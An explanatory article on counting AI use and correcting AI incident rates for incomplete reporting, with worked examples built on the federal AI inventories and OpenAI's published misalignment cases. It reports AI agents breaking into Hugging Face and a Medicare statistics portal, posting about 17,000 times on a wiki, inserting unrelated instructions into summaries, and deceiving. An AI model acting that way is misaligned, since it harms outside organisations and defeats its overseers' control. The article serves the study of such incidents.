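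The 2025 inventory is harder to interpret. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses of AI across roughly 40 agencies, up nearly 70% from the year before. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman said the agency's actual use hadn't changed much and attributed the jump to new reporting requirements, which led it to list research projects it had previously left out. Excluding NASA, the total grew by about 51%.

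NASA listed 390 uses of AI in its 2022 inventory, which GAO found had wrongly included research. Its use of AI appears to have grown by 9% since 2022 or almost 24-fold since 2024, but neither figure measures adoption. The government could fix this by marking research entries in every year's inventory, so that analysts could calculate growth with or without them.

Definitions also changed for the riskiest uses. In 2024, about 16% of entries carried a label for uses that affect people's rights or safety. In 2025, a single "high-impact" label with different criteria replaced the earlier ones, and the share fell to 12%. The drop doesn't show that federal AI became less risky, because NASA added hundreds of research entries to the total and almost none to the high-impact group. Agencies also put 110 uses in a new class for systems that would normally count as high-impact but that the agency had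 decided were not. Excluding NASA and counting those 110 uses as high-impact gives a 2025 share of about 17%.

The 3,600 entries include pilots, uses not yet deployed, and retired uses (about 9% of the total), so the figure isn't a count of AI systems in operation. It also leaves out intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which had 378 uses in February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*.

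A complete inventory entry may still lack the information needed to estimate exposure. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that the Department of Homeland Security filled in the required fields in January 2026 but gave little detail on how well its immigration-enforcement tools performed. Counting entries also gives equal weight to a chatbot that 50,000 employees use every day and a tool that one laboratory uses twice a year.

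### User totals, conversations and surveys

To measure how much people use AI, analysts mostly rely on three kinds of source:

| Source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A company's user total | Accounts active in a week or month | How much each person does, and people who reach the model through another company's product |
| A study of one provider's conversations | What people ask for and what the model does | Other providers, and customers whose data the provider may not study |
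| A survey | What people say they use, across all providers | Use that people don't notice or remember, and software agents running unattended |

Adding user totals from different companies counts people who use more than one company's products more than once. If two companies each have 100 million weekly users and 40 million people use both, the total is 160 million people, not 200 million. Weekly and monthly totals aren't comparable, because somebody who opens an app once a month counts in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals.

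Conversation records contain far more detail, but their coverage depends on privacy settings and contracts. Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, reports that OpenAI can't train its models on data from business customers. A study limited to the data OpenAI can train on would miss most office work, and its results might not apply there.

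Surveys have the broadest reach, and only they include people who don't use AI at all, but they measure the amount of use poorly. A person can say whether they used a chatbot last week but probably not how many questions they asked. They also may not know that their bank's help page runs on a language model.

All three leave out AI that a company uses only internally. This matters for safety because a developer's staff usually work with new models first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model designed to work for long periods, then paused access after seeing failures that its tests hadn't caught. Any count of customers would miss the sessions that produced these failures, which belong in a count of incidents.

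### Dividing one incomplete record by another

An incident rate has a numerator, the number of incidents, and a denominator, the amount of use. Both usually come from incomplete records. Correcting each for its coverage gives

true rate = recorded rate × (coverage of use / coverage of incidents)

Suppose a company records 40 incidents in 2 million sessions one year and 90 incidents in 3 million sessions the next. The recorded rate rises from 20 to 30 per million. Now suppose that the session counts are complete, but that staff and customers reported only 30% of incidents in the first year and 50% in the second:

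| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 90 |
| Sessions | 2 million | 3 million |
| Recorded rate per million | 20 | 30 |
| Share of incidents reported | 30% | 50% |
| True incidents | 133 | 180 |
| True rate per million | 67 | 60 |

The number of incidents rose, but the true incident rate fell by 10%. The recorded rate rose by a factor of 1.5, so the true rate would have risen only if the share of incidents reported had grown by a smaller factor. If 30% of incidents were reported at the start, the true rate would be unchanged if 45% were reported at the end.

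A significance test would not have caught the problem, because it can't distinguish more incidents from better reporting. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the difference between the recorded rates is √(40/2² + 90/3²) ≈ 4.5 per million. The recorded rise of 10 is more than twice that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After the correction, the fall of about 7 per million has a standard error of about 12, even if the reporting shares are exactly right. The company therefore has no good evidence that incidents became more common or that its systems became safer.

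Leaving sessions out of the denominator has the opposite effect and makes the incident rate look too high. If the second-year count of 3 million sessions omits another million that employees ran internally, but the incident reports cover those sessions, the true rate is 180 / 4 million, or 45 per million, rather than 60. The simplest remedy is to make both records cover the same activity, even if that means dropping some incidents. For example, an analyst who has data only on customer sessions should exclude incidents from internal use.

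The unit of use can change too. A session may be a single question or a day of work by an agent, and a longer session gives the agent more chances to do something wrong. If average session length doubles and nothing else changes, incidents per session may double while incidents per hour stay the same.

Incident counts from automatic monitoring still need correction. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the company's system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. Suppose a monitor raises 200 flags, of which 60% are real incidents, and catches 80% of all real incidents. The true number is then 200 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 150. People can estimate the 60% by checking a sample of flags. To estimate the 80%, they also have to look for incidents in sessions the monitor didn't flag, which is slower because most of those sessions will contain none.

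User complaints are another incomplete source. OpenAI used AI to review millions of conversations and found violations of its rules for model behaviour about twice as often in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Searching those conversations is an efficient way to find problems, but applying their violation rate to all conversations would overstate how common violations are. The review also found problems that users seemed not to notice, which a count of complaints would miss.

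### Correcting recent counts for late reports

Reports often arrive weeks or months after an incident, so the latest months in a record nearly always show too few incidents. An analyst can correct for this by measuring how much the counts for earlier months grew as reports came in. Insurers use this approach, called the chain-ladder method, to estimate unreported claims.

In this invented record, the analyst is working at a point when April's incidents have had one month to come in and March's have had two:

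| Month of the incident | Reported within 1 month | Within 2 months | Within 3 months | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| February | 14 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| March | 8 | 13 | not yet known | 16 |
| April | 10 | not yet known | not yet known | 18 |

The latest recorded counts for January to April are 18, 24, 13 and 10. Between the first and second months of reporting, the combined count for January to March grew from 32 to 48, a factor of 1.5. Between the second and third, the combined count for January and February grew from 35 to 42, a factor of 1.2. The corrected estimates are therefore 13 × 1.2 ≈ 16 for March and 10 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 18 for April, which is level with January. Without this correction, the counts appear to show a steep fall since February.

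The April estimate is also the least certain, because the method multiplies any chance variation by 1.8. If three fewer people had reported promptly, the estimate would be about 13 instead of 18. The analyst should publish a range for recent months, or leave the latest month out of the trend.

The method assumes that no reports arrive after three months and that reporting delays stay the same. It doesn't account for incidents that nobody ever reports, so estimating the total number of incidents also requires dividing the estimated final count by the share that people eventually report.

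The average delay among reports received so far is too short, because the slowest reports haven't come in. Comparing delays can also mislead when cases are published together, as with six that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, which makes the delays to publication 114, 69 and 38 days. The later discoveries have shorter delays because OpenAI published all the cases on the same day, so the decline doesn't show that the company is getting faster.

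### OpenAI's published cases

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was training had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It then set up a public page for cases in which its models acted against instructions or without authorisation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page had 19 cases by 16 October. Most were from May or June, and the latest was from 6 October.

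These records don't establish that misbehaviour peaked in early summer. All four cases that OpenAI added that week happened in June, and the company didn't learn of three of them until August or September. Incidents from August and September may take just as long to surface. But a real fall is plausible, because OpenAI has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and testing.

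OpenAI is still searching its old records. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) describes a review of about 50 petabytes of data, using roughly 7,000 AI chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The number of cases found for each month therefore depends on how much of that month's data the company has searched. For example, if it had found eight cases after searching 80% of June's records and two after searching 10% of August's, and the searched records were typical, the estimated totals would be 10 for June and 20 for August. Outsiders could make this correction if OpenAI published the share searched for each month.

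The chain-ladder method wouldn't work well here because nineteen cases are too few, a one-off search of old records brings in cases at a pace that won't continue, and OpenAI's procedures have changed. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. These targets can shorten the delay between discovery and publication, but not the time needed to discover a case.

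Forlini puts the earliest of the 19 cases in January. But according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, one of the cases OpenAI published in September happened in October 2025. Either that case isn't among the 19 or one of the dates is wrong.

### Counts of different things

Other counts of the same events use different units. According to Știrile ProTV, a person briefed on the matter said OpenAI had identified about two dozen incidents by mid-September. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. TechSpot notes that a notice doesn't necessarily mean an agent broke into anything, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether information was meant to be public. One incident can also affect many organisations. Dividing 19 by 100 would therefore not give the coverage of the published list.

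Cases vary just as much in size. In one of the September cases, a model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports another episode, in which agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Outside researchers reconstructed that episode from the site's edit history, so their account provided an independent check on OpenAI's disclosures.

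The check revealed a gap in OpenAI's published record. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that company officials knew about the wiki activity and had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company then promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach. Broader reporting criteria are useful, but they will raise the incident count even if the models' behaviour doesn't change.

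The Medicare case shows how late reporting can leave gaps in other people's records. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot reports that the authorities weren't told until September. In July, even a careful count by Australian officials of AI-related breaches of government systems would have missed this one. The confirmed unauthorised access was limited to that portal, and the agents' contact with several other government sites involved public information.

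### Conclusions that need a denominator

OpenAI itself warned that its reports are an initial set and don't show how often its models misbehave. They still support some firm conclusions, because one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen:

| Conclusion | What the records support | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have entered outside organisations' systems without permission | Yes, the Medicare case is enough | Nothing |
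| An affected organisation may not hear for months | Yes | Nothing |
| OpenAI's models misbehaved at least 19 times by October 2026 | Yes, as a minimum | Nothing |
| Misbehaviour is becoming more or less common | No | Agent activity per month, and the share of it that the company has searched |
| OpenAI's models misbehave more than a competitor's | No | The same figures for both companies, and a shared definition |
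| A typical customer faces a given risk | No | Customer incidents and customer use, separate from training and testing |

The 19 cases are a reliable minimum because each describes a particular event, which makes duplicates easy to spot. The number of federal uses that agencies had to list could have been lower than the 1,241 recorded, because hundreds of those entries were research projects, duplicates or not AI.

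The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed incidents months late. Comparing companies by their published cases could reward secrecy. If one company searches all its records and publishes 19 cases while another searches a tenth of its records and publishes three, the second may have had more incidents, probably about 30 if the records it searched were typical.

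A company that reports no incidents also needs to report how many sessions it checked. If it checks 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 300 per million, at 95% confidence. If its checks catch only half of real incidents, that upper limit rises to about 600 per million. If it hasn't checked any sessions, a report of zero incidents puts no limit on the rate.
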